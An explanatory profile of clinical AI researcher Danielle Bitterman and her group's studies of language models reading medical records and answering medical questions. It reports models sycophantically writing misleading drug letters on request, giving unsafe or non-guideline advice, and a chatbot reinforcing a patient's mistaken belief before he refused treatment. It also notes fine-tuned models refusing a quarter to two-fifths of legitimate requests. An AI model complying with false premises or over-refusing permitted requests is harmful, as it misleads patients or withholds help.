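# Danielle Bitterman: radiation oncologist and clinical AI researcher

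## Who is Danielle Bitterman, and what posts has Bitterman held?

Danielle S. Bitterman is a radiation oncologist and AI researcher in Boston. She founded a research group that studies how language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, read medical records and answer medical questions. In its best-known studies, the group looks for cases where the models give wrong or unsafe information. It did most of that work at Harvard Medical School and its affiliated hospitals. Since at least May 2026, her professional society has also listed her as an employee of the drug company AstraZeneca, and it is unclear which of her earlier posts she still holds.

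Radiation oncologists treat cancer with radiation. They decide with the patient whether radiation is worth giving, mark on a scan the tumour and the organs to spare, prescribe the dose, and help the patient manage side effects. (Radiologists mostly read scans to make diagnoses.) The job produces a lot of writing, most of which ends up in the electronic health record (EHR), the patient's digital medical file. Some of an EHR, such as laboratory results, is in a form that a computer can sort, but much of the rest is free text. If a patient had 60 gray of radiation to the chest in 2019 and then had trouble swallowing, those facts may exist only in a paragraph that a doctor typed after a clinic visit.

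Extracting them from free text as structured facts is called information extraction. It is a task in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that gets computers to analyse and produce human language. NLP is decades old, but large language models (LLMs) have dominated it since about 2022. These models are trained on very large amounts of text to predict and generate language. Their medical uses multiplied after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, according to *Same child, different risk*, a study of demographic bias in what LLMs say about childhood obesity. They now include patient education, symptom checking and support for clinical decisions. The same study cites survey evidence from 2024 that lay users found LLMs about as trustworthy as search engines for health questions, so a model's mistakes can reach patients without a doctor reviewing them first.

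Researchers usually measure how good a model is with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring and comparing models. Medical benchmarks tend to consist of exam questions, curated clinical questions or short standardised case descriptions, and the score is the share that the model gets right. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) argues that real conversations in a clinic look nothing like this, so accuracy scores miss risks to patients. In its stress tests, extra training on medical material made models less fair and their logic less stable. Bitterman's own field of "evaluation and risk monitoring" is largely about this gap between a good score and safe behaviour.

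### Medical training

Bitterman earned her undergraduate degree at Columbia University and finished medical school at New York University in 2016. She completed an internship in internal medicine at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in 2017, then trained in radiation oncology until 2021. Mass General Brigham's physician directory has two entries for the radiation oncology training, one at Massachusetts General Hospital and one at Brigham and Women's, both dated 2021. Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, where she has practised, lists a single residency in the Harvard Radiation Oncology Program. The three listings almost certainly cover the same four years, since the Harvard program trains its residents at several hospitals.

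During residency, she joined Guergana Savova's language-processing laboratory in the Computational Health Informatics Program at Boston Children's Hospital, and she completed a postdoctoral fellowship in NLP in the same program. Neither hospital's biography of her gives dates for the fellowship.

In 2025 she added a certificate in clinical informatics from the American Board of Preventive Medicine. This medical subspecialty covers how hospitals collect, store and use information, including the software doctors use every day. She had already been publishing on language models for some time, so the certificate looks more like formal recognition of existing work than a change of direction.

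Dana-Farber lists Bitterman's clinical interests as artificial intelligence, bioethics, informatics, natural language processing (NLP) and palliative care, the only treatment on the list, which aims to relieve symptoms. The list is unusual for a cancer doctor because it names no tumour type, whereas many radiation oncologists specialise in one part of the body, such as the breast or the prostate. Dana-Farber also credits her with work on prospective clinical trials of AI in cancer care. These trials enrol patients and follow them forward in time, which is more expensive and far less common than testing a model on old records.

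### Hospital, university and health-system posts

A biography like Bitterman's looks more crowded than it is because of how academic medicine in Boston is organized. Harvard Medical School does not own hospitals. Independent hospitals employ the doctors, and the school gives many of them faculty titles. A research program may add a third affiliation, so the work of a single week can appear as three or four entries on a curriculum vitae.

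Bitterman was a radiation oncologist in the department shared by Brigham and Women's and Dana-Farber, where she saw adult and elderly patients. She was also an assistant professor of radiation oncology at Harvard Medical School; assistant professor is normally the first professorial rank. Her laboratory was part of the Artificial Intelligence in Medicine (AIM) Program at Mass General Brigham, the health system that includes Massachusetts General and Brigham and Women's.

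The speaker biographies for the National Cancer Institute's *DCTD Workshop*, a meeting on large AI models for cancer, list a fourth post for Bitterman, Clinical Lead for Data Science/AI at Mass General Brigham Digital, which runs the health system's information technology. The biography gives no duties or dates. Going by the title, she works in the part of the organisation that has to manage AI products once doctors are using them, as well as in the part that studies them. Other biographies of Bitterman omit this post, as does the shorter of the two versions that the institute printed.

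### The Artificial Intelligence in Medicine Program

The Artificial Intelligence in Medicine (AIM) Program is a group of independent laboratories that share a platform. *About AIM* describes the program's mission as speeding up the use of AI algorithms in medical science and clinical practice. The program is based at Mass General Brigham and includes investigators from Dana-Farber, Harvard Medical School and the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Its data scientists, computer scientists and physicians work together on projects that range from developing algorithms to testing them in clinical trials.

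Hugo Aerts, a Harvard professor, directs the Artificial Intelligence in Medicine Program. He works mainly on medical images, and ScienceNews.dk's *Hugo Aerts* credits him with advancing quantitative imaging and radiomics, the practice of computing many measurements from a scan to find ones that predict how a disease will progress. The program's *People* page lists four faculty members under Aerts: Raymond Mak, Michael Lu, Benjamin Kann and Bitterman. Several dozen research scholars, fellows, residents and affiliated faculty are listed below them, including Shan Chen and Jack Gallifant, who worked with Bitterman on language models.

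Most of the program's output concerns imaging. Of the 19 research headlines on the Artificial Intelligence in Medicine Program's home page in May 2026, three were about language models, which covered answering patients' messages, ChatGPT's cancer treatment recommendations, and finding social determinants of health (circumstances such as housing or employment that affect a person's health) in clinical notes. Most of the others concerned scans, X-rays or photographs. One team estimated people's biological age from pictures of their faces, another tracked muscle mass in children, and a third validated a lung cancer prediction model in 14,737 patients. Language models, Bitterman's subject, were a minority interest in the program, but she was not alone in it. When the program announced the social determinants study in January 2024, it tagged Aerts, Mak and Kann alongside her and Chen.

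The program spans hospital and university, as its members' affiliations show. *Artificial intelligence research in radiation oncology* (Hoebers, Wee and colleagues, 2024), a practical guide for clinicians, lists Bitterman, Mak, Aerts and Kann among its co-authors. Its affiliation line gives AIM, Mass General Brigham and Harvard Medical School together, as if they were one address. Mak's Harvard Medical School profile similarly lists an associate professorship at the hospital system, the school and the program. Because the hospitals have the patients, scans and records, a laboratory inside the hospital system is close to the data it needs and to the doctors who might use what it builds.

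### AstraZeneca and other disclosed interests

The strongest evidence of a change is Bitterman's entry in the list of members' financial interests published by ASTRO, the American Society for Radiation Oncology. It lists her employer as AstraZeneca and her title as "VP, AI for Clinical Development". The entry was the same on 15 May 2026 and 24 November 2026. It is the only public record of the appointment found, and it gives no start date.

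The rest of the entry lists smaller interests. Bitterman sits on the advisory boards of BlueClay Health and Mercurial AI, and the Mercurial AI payments have an end date of 1 January 2029. She consults for Inspire Exercise Medicine and is associate editor for radiation oncology at HemOnc.org, an online reference on cancer treatments. She declares no ownership stakes. She also lists a consultancy for Mass General Brigham. People do not usually describe their main employer as a consulting client, which suggests that her relationship with the health system has changed, but the entry's heading still places her at Brigham and Women's and Dana-Farber.

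AstraZeneca has not publicly described Bitterman's own duties, but a recruitment notice gives a fair idea of the function named in her title. AstraZeneca's *Senior Director, Head of AI for Clinical Development, Early Oncology* (2026), posted in Boston at the start of June, describes AI for Clinical Development as a team "being built from the ground up" inside a research unit called AI Science & Innovation. The team's purpose is to use AI in the design, running and analysis of drug trials. The work is divided between early and late trials, and between cancer drugs and the company's other medicines, with a head for each part.

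The advertised post covers early cancer trials, known as Phase I and II, in which researchers look for a safe dose and the first signs that a drug works. The person hired would lead about five scientists and engineers in choosing doses, finding biological markers that predict who will respond, spotting early signs of benefit or harm, and building "digital twins", computer models that predict how a patient is likely to fare. The team would also supply the AI part of the evidence that the company sends to regulators. The notice does not name Bitterman, so it should not be read as a description of her job. The company wants candidates with strong experience in benchmarking and evaluating AI in clinical settings, which is close to what her Harvard group did.

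A LinkedIn post by Jorge Reis-Filho, then AstraZeneca's chief of AI for science innovation, weakly suggests that Bitterman had not yet joined the company in 2025. In the post, *AI as a Defining Force*, Reis-Filho looked back on that year and thanked six people, including Bitterman, for conversations that had broadened his view of AI in medicine. He contrasted their "external perspective" with that of colleagues inside the company. The post is not an employment record, however, and Reis-Filho may have used the phrase loosely. Reis-Filho has since left AstraZeneca, as BioCentury's *AI exec Reis-Filho leaves AstraZeneca for strategy role at Foresite Labs* (2026) reported on 20 August.

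Meanwhile several institutions went on publishing the academic titles, some of them after the AstraZeneca entry had appeared.

| Source | As it stood on | Position given for Bitterman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dana-Farber Cancer Institute | 3 March 2026 | Physician and researcher with a laboratory |
| National Cancer Institute | 3 May 2026 | Harvard assistant professor, AIM faculty, radiation oncologist at Brigham and Women's, clinical lead at Mass General Brigham Digital |
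| Mass General Brigham | 11 May 2026 | Radiation oncologist at Dana-Farber Brigham Cancer Center |
| ASTRO | 15 May and 24 November 2026 | AstraZeneca vice-president; consultant to Mass General Brigham; heading still gives Brigham and Women's/Dana-Farber |
| World Medical Innovation Forum | 23 July 2026 | Harvard assistant professor, AIM physician-scientist, radiation oncologist |
| Artificial Intelligence in Medicine Program | 31 August 2026 | Faculty member |

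A financial disclosure is a better guide to Bitterman's main employer in 2026 than a conference biography or staff list, because its purpose is to record who pays someone. Conference biographies and staff lists often stay up for years after they stop being true. The opening of the July 2026 forum biography, for instance, matches word for word the one on the World Medical Innovation Forum's 2025 site, so it probably describes her position in 2025. The National Cancer Institute's speaker list may also be out of date. It includes Susan Galbraith, AstraZeneca's head of cancer research, under her company title, so industry affiliations were allowed. Either Bitterman had not yet joined AstraZeneca when she supplied her biography, or she spoke in her academic capacity.

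Her list of paid interests is a much less reliable guide to which posts she has given up. Doctors who move to industry sometimes keep a part-time clinic, an unpaid faculty title or a role supervising their remaining students, and such a list need not mention any of these. Bitterman may have left Harvard and the hospitals entirely, or she may have kept one or more of her old posts in a reduced form.

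## How did a radiation oncologist come to work on language models?

Bitterman began working on language models in 2018, when she joined Savova's laboratory at Boston Children's. In *What Will It Take to Translate AI Research into Clinical Advances?*, published in Harvard Medical School's magazine, Bitterman (2025) recalled that some sceptical colleagues often asked why she did not leave computer science to the engineers and simply use their tools. Radiation oncology residents usually do research somewhere between basic science and clinical studies, and natural language processing falls outside that range.

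She arrived at about the time Google released BERT, a forerunner of today's LLMs. Google had trained BERT on a large body of ordinary text by hiding some of the words and having the model predict them. Other researchers could then adapt it to a particular job through fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of texts that people had labelled with the right answers. This suited hospitals, which have few labelled examples because labelling takes up experts' time. BERT was also small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, so patients' records did not have to leave the hospital.

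By the time ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Bitterman had her own laboratory. Until then, she had mostly worked on extracting facts from doctors' notes, starting with details of radiation treatment.

### Why radiotherapy is hard to find in a medical record

About half of all cancer patients have radiotherapy at some point, according to an estimate cited in *Extracting Relations between Radiotherapy Treatment Details* (Bitterman, Miller and colleagues, 2020). But cancer registries, the databases that track cases across a population, record it in little detail or leave it out. A drug prescription has a name, a dose and a schedule, while radiation has to fit each patient's anatomy and often comes in several phases. Descriptions of it are therefore more like a surgeon's account of an operation, and they use jargon that most doctors never learn.

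Take an invented sentence from a clinic note:

> In spring 2021 he received 45 Gy in 25 daily fractions to the pelvis, then a boost of 5.4 Gy in 3 fractions to the rectal tumour. His left hip, treated in 2018, is pain-free.

Gy stands for gray, the unit of dose. A fraction is one treatment session, and a boost is an extra phase that brings a smaller area up to a higher dose. Information extraction has to turn the sentence into something like this:

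| | First phase | Boost | Earlier treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dose | 45 Gy | 5.4 Gy | not stated |
| Fractions | 25 | 3 | not stated |
| Frequency | daily | not stated | not stated |
| Site | pelvis | rectal tumour | left hip |
| Date | spring 2021 | spring 2021 (implied) | 2018 |

The software first finds the individual details, such as doses, sites and dates, then decides which of them belong together. The second step is difficult because the details closest to each other in a sentence don't always belong together. In the invented sentence, four words separate "pelvis" from "5.4 Gy" and five separate "5.4 Gy" from "rectal tumour", so a program that joined each dose to the nearest body part would assign the boost to the whole pelvis. The tumour lies inside the pelvis and received both doses, 50.4 Gy in all. A doctor considering more radiation there would need to know that total.

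### Linking each dose to the right site

The 2020 study, which Bitterman wrote with Savova, the NLP researcher Timothy Miller and Raymond Mak of the radiation oncology department, dealt only with the second step. People had already marked the details in each text. The team paired every dose with each of the other details near it and had a model classify each pair as one of five kinds of link, such as dose and site, or as unlinked. The data were 270 treatment descriptions from HemOnc.org, 73 from a state cancer registry and 79 notes by clinicians.

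Researchers usually score this kind of work with F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision, the share of the model's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the notes contain 100 boosts and a model flags 120, of which 90 are real, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.82. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

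A fine-tuned BERT model reached a macro-F1 of 0.88, and a neural network of a different design reached 0.86. The amount of surrounding text mattered more than the choice of model. When the team roughly doubled it, the scores fell to 0.85 and 0.82, perhaps because clinical notes repeat so many similar doses and sites. Phrases such as "PTV1 and PTV2 received 45 and 50.4 Gy, respectively" also caused errors, since they put two separate treatments side by side. (PTV is the volume of tissue that the beams are meant to cover.)

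Three years later, *An End-to-End Natural Language Processing System for Automatically Extracting Radiation Therapy Events* (Bitterman, Goldner and colleagues, 2023) combined both steps in one system, with some hand-written rules alongside the fine-tuned models. Savova, Miller and Mak were again co-authors. The system's overall F1 was 0.81. It found doses almost perfectly (0.96) but was much weaker on treatment sites (0.67), probably because a dose is a number with a unit, while doctors can describe a body site in many ways. This weakness is serious because a recorded dose is of little use to someone who doesn't know which part of the body received it.

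### Grading a side effect

The next study, *Natural language processing to automatically extract the presence and severity of esophagitis* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023), came from Bitterman's own laboratory. Esophagitis is an inflammation of the gullet. Radiation for lung cancer often causes it because the beams inevitably pass through part of the gullet. Bad cases can lead to malnutrition, a hospital stay or an early end to treatment. Most knowledge of such side effects comes from clinical trials, but the paper cites studies of single hospitals' records that found rates up to ten times higher than the trials reported. Doctors record esophagitis almost entirely in free text, so counting cases normally means reading charts.

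Shan Chen and Marco Guevara were the first two authors, and Savova, Miller and Mak contributed. The main data were 1,524 notes from 124 lung cancer patients. Bitterman and a data scientist labelled the notes with the National Cancer Institute's standard grades for side effects, which run from 1 (mild) to 5 (fatal). None of the notes described a case above grade 3. The team then added 2,420 notes in which a doctor had already entered a grade in a form. Those grades were less reliable because doctors often copy them from one visit to the next, but adding the notes still raised the scores by at least 0.03.

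The best model was PubMedBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text. The team fine-tuned it for three tasks of increasing difficulty, then tested it without further training on 345 notes from patients with esophageal cancer.

| Task | Macro-F1, lung cancer notes | Macro-F1, esophageal cancer notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any esophagitis, or none | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Grade 2–3, or milder | 0.82 | 0.74 |
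| None, grade 1, or grade 2–3 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

The second task is the most useful to a clinic, because patients start to need medical treatment at around grade 2. The most common false alarm was a note that mentioned only difficulty swallowing, which did not count as esophagitis under the labelling rules. A tumour in the gullet makes swallowing difficult even without esophagitis, which may explain part of the drop in the right-hand column.

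Chen and colleagues also checked the diagnosis codes that hospitals use for billing. Twelve of the 13 patients in the lung cancer test set had esophagitis. The model identified all 12, but only four of them had a code for it. Thirteen patients is a very small test, but the codes did badly across the whole group too, with only 25 of the 124 patients having a code for esophagitis.

### Housing, transport and other social circumstances

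Radiotherapy can mean travelling to a hospital every weekday for weeks, so a patient without a car or a nearby relative may miss sessions. In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024) set out to find such problems in clinic notes. After interviewing social workers, resource specialists and oncologists, they chose six categories: employment, housing, transport, relationship status, social support and whether the patient had a child under 18. Savova and Mak were co-authors again.

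The team labelled 800 notes from 770 radiotherapy patients sentence by sentence. Only about 3% of the sentences mentioned any of the six categories, and 20 of the nearly 30,000 training sentences were about housing. So the team had GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, write extra example sentences. These helped the smaller models and the rarest categories most.

The best models came from Flan-T5, a Google family much larger than BERT. To fine-tune the largest version, which has 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the team trained only 18 million. The best macro-F1 was about 0.70, both for finding any mention of the six categories and for finding adverse mentions, such as unemployment or having no way to get to the clinic. The scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.57 on notes from the intensive care units of another Boston hospital.

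The gap between the model and billing codes was even wider than for esophagitis. Of 48 test patients with at least one adverse circumstance in their notes, the model identified 45 and the codes identified one. Some of that gap probably comes from the study's broad definition of "adverse", which included being single, being widowed or having a young child. Doctors have little reason to enter a code for any of these. These counts leave out false alarms, but the model also scored higher on patient-level macro-F1, which accounts for them (0.71 against 0.17).

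GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was harder to compare fairly. Privacy rules kept the team from sending patients' notes to OpenAI, so they compared the models on 480 sentences that GPT-3.5 had written and people had checked. Given ten worked examples, GPT-4 scored 0.88 for any mention, against 0.92 for the fine-tuned model. For adverse mentions, GPT-4 scored 0.90 and the fine-tuned model 0.86. The ranges of uncertainty overlapped heavily. The invented sentences were also far easier than real notes, as the fine-tuned models' scores show. Every one of them mentioned a social circumstance, so the test could not measure how often a model raises a false alarm on an ordinary sentence.

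The team also used the invented sentences to test for bias. They had GPT-4 add a race or ethnicity and a gender to each one, changing "widower" to "Hispanic widower", for example. The added words do not affect whether a sentence mentions housing or a job, so a model's answer should stay the same. When identifying any mention of such circumstances, the fine-tuned model changed its answer in 14.3% of the pairs and ChatGPT in 21.5%. For adverse mentions, the figures were 9.9% and 18.2%.

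ChatGPT changed its answer for any mention significantly more often when the added gender was female than when it was male. The other differences between groups were too small to rule out chance with this number of sentences. Almost any added word might sometimes change a model's answer, so the overall rates are better evidence of instability than of prejudice. Still, a hospital using such a model to decide whom to refer to a social worker would not want the answer to depend on the patient's ethnicity at all.

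### How current models do the same work

Recent general-purpose models often match or beat these scores with written instructions and a few examples, and hospitals can now run some of the commercial ones inside their own secure systems. Wang, Kabir and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records*, did this at Mass General Brigham, where Bitterman's group worked. GPT-5 reached a macro-F1 of 0.89 across seven categories without fine-tuning, which they compared with the 0.71 that Guevara and colleagues had reported. The two numbers are not strictly comparable because Wang and colleagues used a keyword search to choose passages that probably mentioned a social circumstance, whereas the earlier models had to pick such sentences out of whole notes.

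A 2022 competition allows a cleaner comparison because every team searched the same notes for details of tobacco, alcohol and drug use, employment and living situation. Microsoft's fine-tuned system won with a score of 0.889. In *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes*, Dogan, Yu and Peng (2026) gave OpenAI's o4-mini the competition's labelling guidelines and 50 examples, ran it three times on each note and took the majority answer. It scored 0.866 without fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored only 0.591 and sometimes copied facts from the examples instead of the patient's note.

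In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026) credit Bitterman's 2023 system with the first evidence that software could extract a broad range of radiotherapy details from routine notes, but criticize it for needing a great deal of engineering for one task. They gave the same small Llama model instructions and five examples, and used it on German notes about men with prostate cancer. In a test on only ten patients, its answers matched the reference data for 83.8% of the 61 items per patient. An expert who checked the data staff had originally entered by hand found that about 7.5% of it needed correcting.

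Errors in the human labels matter even more in work from the Mayo Clinic. In *RadOnc-GPT*, Holmes, Hao and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to build an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps and often uses other software. The agent retrieved a patient's notes and reports by itself and determined, for instance, whether radiation had damaged the jawbone. Its answers matched the doctors' labels for 84.5% of 233 patients. An independent oncologist reviewed the 36 disagreements and found the original label wrong in 25, which raised the agent's accuracy to 95.2%. The oncologist reviewed only the disagreements, so any cases that the agent and the original doctors both got wrong still count as correct.

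Judging severity or change still seems harder for the models than finding a stated fact. *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that a hospital can run on its own computers on 300 German radiology reports. The models did about as well as people at listing the organs where a cancer had spread, but worse at classifying how it had responded to treatment. Nearly all of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so their results probably understate what the newest models can do.

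## What did Bitterman's group find about errors in chatbots' medical answers?

Between 2023 and 2025, Bitterman's group published five studies of the errors language models make on medical questions. In the first, about a third of ChatGPT's answers on cancer treatment included something outside national guidelines. In the last, models wrote false claims about medicines when asked to, although they had the knowledge to recognise them as false. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested, and some resist false beliefs much better.

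Shan Chen was first or joint first author of all five studies. According to the profile *Shan Chen*, Chen studied mathematics, Japanese and linguistics at St. Olaf College and took a master's degree in computational linguistics at Brandeis University before starting a doctorate under Hugo Aerts and Bitterman. Google gave Chen a PhD fellowship in natural language processing in 2024. Jack Gallifant, joint first author of two of the studies, is a physician who worked on digital tools for Britain's National Health Service, according to Harvard-MGB AIM's profile *Jack Gallifant*. The profiles list Chen as a doctoral student and Gallifant as a postdoctoral fellow but are undated, so these positions may have changed.

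Aerts, who directs the program that housed the group, co-wrote all five papers. Leo Anthony Celi, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, worked on three. Thomas Hartvigsen, of the University of Virginia's School of Data Science, worked on two.

### Cancer treatment advice

In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, Chen, Kann and colleagues asked it how to treat breast, prostate and lung cancer (*Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information*, 2023). They wrote 26 descriptions of a diagnosis and asked about each in four wordings, for a total of 104 questions. Three oncologists scored each answer against the 2021 guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres, and the majority view decided the score. The team used that year's guidelines because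 the model's training data ended in September 2021.

ChatGPT recommended at least one treatment in 102 of the 104 answers. All 102 included a treatment from the guidelines, but 35 (34%) also included one that departed at least partly from them. Such errors are hard to catch, even for experts, because most of the answer is right. In 13 answers, the chatbot recommended something that was not part of any guideline treatment. These recommendations were typically for a local treatment for cancer that had already spread, or a newer type of drug that the guidelines did not recommend for that diagnosis.

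When the question asked for treatment "according to NCCN", ChatGPT mixed guideline and non-guideline treatments in five of 26 answers, compared with eight to 11 for each of the other three wordings. Few patients would know to add that phrase. All three oncologists agreed on only 62% of the scores. They often disagreed because ChatGPT had listed several treatments without specifying which ones to combine.

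The study tested one model at one point in time. It measured departures from guidelines, which do not always harm patients, and it did not establish what happens when a doctor reads the model's answer before the patient does.

### Drafting replies to patients

In 2023 Epic, a large American maker of electronic health record software, began using GPT-4 to draft replies to the messages that patients send through hospital websites. Doctors edit the drafts before sending them. *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) tested this arrangement at Brigham and Women's Hospital with made-up patients. GPT-4 wrote 100 short cases, each with a cancer patient's question about a symptom, and Bitterman edited them to make them realistic. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages in their own words, then edited GPT-4's drafts until the oncologists would have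 been willing to send them. Each doctor handled 26 cases, making 156 assessments in total.

In 11 of those assessments (7.1%), the oncologist judged that the unedited draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death. Most of the dangerous drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was or failed to convey it. Such a draft might explain a symptom correctly but not tell the patient to come to hospital that day. Exam-style benchmarks are likely to miss this sort of mistake because they mostly test medical facts.

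The oncologists reported that the draft made them more efficient in 77% of the assessments. But the drafts also changed what they told patients. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. GPT-4's drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the doctors' own replies, and fewer direct instructions, such as to come in for an examination. After editing, the content was still much closer to the drafts than to what doctors wrote unaided. Agreement between doctors also rose, from 0.10 to 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

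Chen and colleagues interpreted these changes as a sign of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they would have answered differently on their own. The evidence for this is only suggestive. Two doctors who edit the same text will probably end up with similar replies whatever they think of the case, and a busy doctor may leave advice out of a 34-word message to save time. Because the patients were simulated, the team also couldn't find out which replies would have led to better care. Still, a hospital that buys such a tool to save typing may also change the medical advice its patients get.

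Later tools for drafting replies to patients seem better but still need checking. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated draft replies to 51 patient messages and preferred those from two institution-managed systems to Epic's. The ratings differed most on completeness and empathy, and less on correctness. The clinicians still occasionally had concerns about the medical recommendations.

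### Drug names and demographic associations

In its next two studies, the group looked for weaknesses that ordinary benchmark scores don't show. Patients often call a drug by its brand name, such as Tylenol, while exam questions nearly always use the generic name, such as acetaminophen (paracetamol in many countries). In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic names with brand names in 726 questions from two medical benchmarks, MedQA and MedMCQA. Gallifant and Bitterman, both doctors, removed questions in which the swap changed the meaning. The team called the resulting set of questions RABBITS.

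The right answers stayed the same, but the 23 models' accuracy fell by about four percentage points on average. GPT-4o fell from 90.4% to 87.4%, and Llama-3-70B, a large open model, from 76.6% to 69.7%. The larger models could match brand names to generic names more than 97% of the time when asked directly, so they sometimes failed to use a fact they could recall.

The team suspected that the models had partly memorised the benchmarks. In Dolma, a public collection of training text, they found passages overlapping with 99% of the MedQA test questions and 34% of the MedMCQA ones. But scores fell further on MedMCQA, so leaked questions may have hidden the models' weakness on MedQA more than they caused it.

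Many generic names also have an ending that marks the type of drug, such as "-pril" or "-olol", which most brand names lack. *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), from the non-profit institute Ai2, tested the institute's open model Olmo 3. The model appeared to rely on these endings for 12–18% of the drugs tested, and showed little sign of specific knowledge about another 51–59%. A model that relies on them would probably do worse when a question uses the brand name.

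The other study dealt with associations between diseases and groups of people. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, measured how likely a model found sentences stating that patients with a certain disease are usually, say, Black or female. For each of 89 diseases, this gave a ranking of groups. For the 15 diseases with usable official American figures, the team compared the model's ranking with the real one using Kendall's tau:

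τ = (pairs of groups in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. Among the widely used open models the team tested, the median was −0.05 and the highest was 0.33. Extra training on medical text did not bring the models' rankings closer to reality, nor did the training developers use to make models more helpful and less harmful.

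One likely source of the problem is the text that models learn from. In The Pile, a large public training collection, white people were the racial or ethnic group mentioned most often near 87 of the 89 diseases, but Indigenous people often ranked first in the official figures. The mention counts are rough because the software couldn't tell "white" as a race from the "white" in "white blood cells". The likelihood a model assigns to a sentence is also an indirect measure, because a model with skewed associations might still give the correct figure if asked. *Cross-Care* did not test whether the associations led to worse medical advice.

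### Going along with a false belief

RABBITS had shown that models could match the two names of a drug. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) used this ability to test sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's request or belief even when it is wrong. If a model can match the names but still writes that one is safer than the other, a lack of knowledge can't explain the error.

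Suppose a user tells a chatbot that Tylenol has new side effects and asks for a persuasive letter advising people to take acetaminophen instead. Tylenol is acetaminophen, so anyone who followed the letter would keep taking the same drug while believing they had avoided its risks. The chatbot should decline and explain that the two are the same, but a sycophantic one would write the letter, and write it convincingly. The user may not mean any harm, since many people don't know what is in the medicines they buy.

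The team made requests of this kind for 50 pairs of names, for drugs ranging from very common to rarer, and sent them to five models. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sorted the answers by whether they complied with the request and whether they pointed out the flaw. Two of the researchers checked 50 of these classifications, and Claude's matched theirs 98% of the time.

GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the misleading text in all 50 cases, Llama3-8B in 47 and Llama3-70B in 29. The team then tried two changes to the request, one telling the model that it was allowed to refuse and the other telling it to first recall how the brand and generic names match.

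| Model | Refused the plain request | Refused with both additions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Llama3-70B | 21 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Llama3-8B | 3 of 50 | at least 33 of 50 |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave the right reason in all 47 of their refusals. Llama3-8B mostly refused without giving the right reason, so it may have been responding to the added words as a cue to refuse rather than to the flaw in the request. Permission to refuse alone led GPT-4 and GPT-4o to turn down more than 60% of the requests, but it made little difference to the Llama models.

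A company could easily tell a chatbot in its standing instructions that it may refuse. Chen and colleagues point out that the reminder about drug names is much less practical, because someone has to know in advance which fact the user will get wrong.

The team also fine-tuned the two smallest models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B. They collected 300 examples of how larger models, given both additions, had responded to the misleading requests, and trained the small models to respond the same way to the plain requests. Training the Llama model took less than an hour and would have cost under $10 on rented computers.

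The training carried over to drugs not in the examples. Of 100 requests about cancer drugs, GPT-4o-mini refused 12 before the training and all 100 after it, giving the right reason in 79. Llama3-8B refused 30 before and 99 after, giving the right reason in 70. Both models also improved on nonmedical requests with false premises, such as treating a writer and the writer's pen name as two people. Their scores on ten general and medical benchmarks barely changed.

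A model that refuses everything would do perfectly on such a test, so the team also wrote 20 sensible requests. Ten concerned real drug safety recalls, and the rest involved cancelled events or government announcements. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama3-8B with 12. Chen and colleagues considered this a successful balance, noting that the models always explained their refusals. That seems generous, since GPT-4o-mini refused a quarter of the legitimate requests and Llama3-8B two-fifths, and a chatbot that won't help announce a real drug recall can also put people at risk. Twenty requests are too few to estimate the refusal rates precisely, but they do not look negligible.

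There is also some doubt about what the main test measured. A request for a persuasive letter is a writing task, and a model may comply even if it would correct a patient who simply asked whether Tylenol and acetaminophen differ. The letter would mislead its readers either way, so the safety problem is real, but a 100% compliance rate on this task does not mean that a chatbot will endorse every false medical belief.

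### How newer models respond

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a chatbot reinforced a patient's mistake. In 2025, an elderly man with leukaemia became convinced, with an AI's encouragement, that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. He refused the treatment even after two doctors contradicted the AI, and by the time he agreed to it, it was too late to save him.

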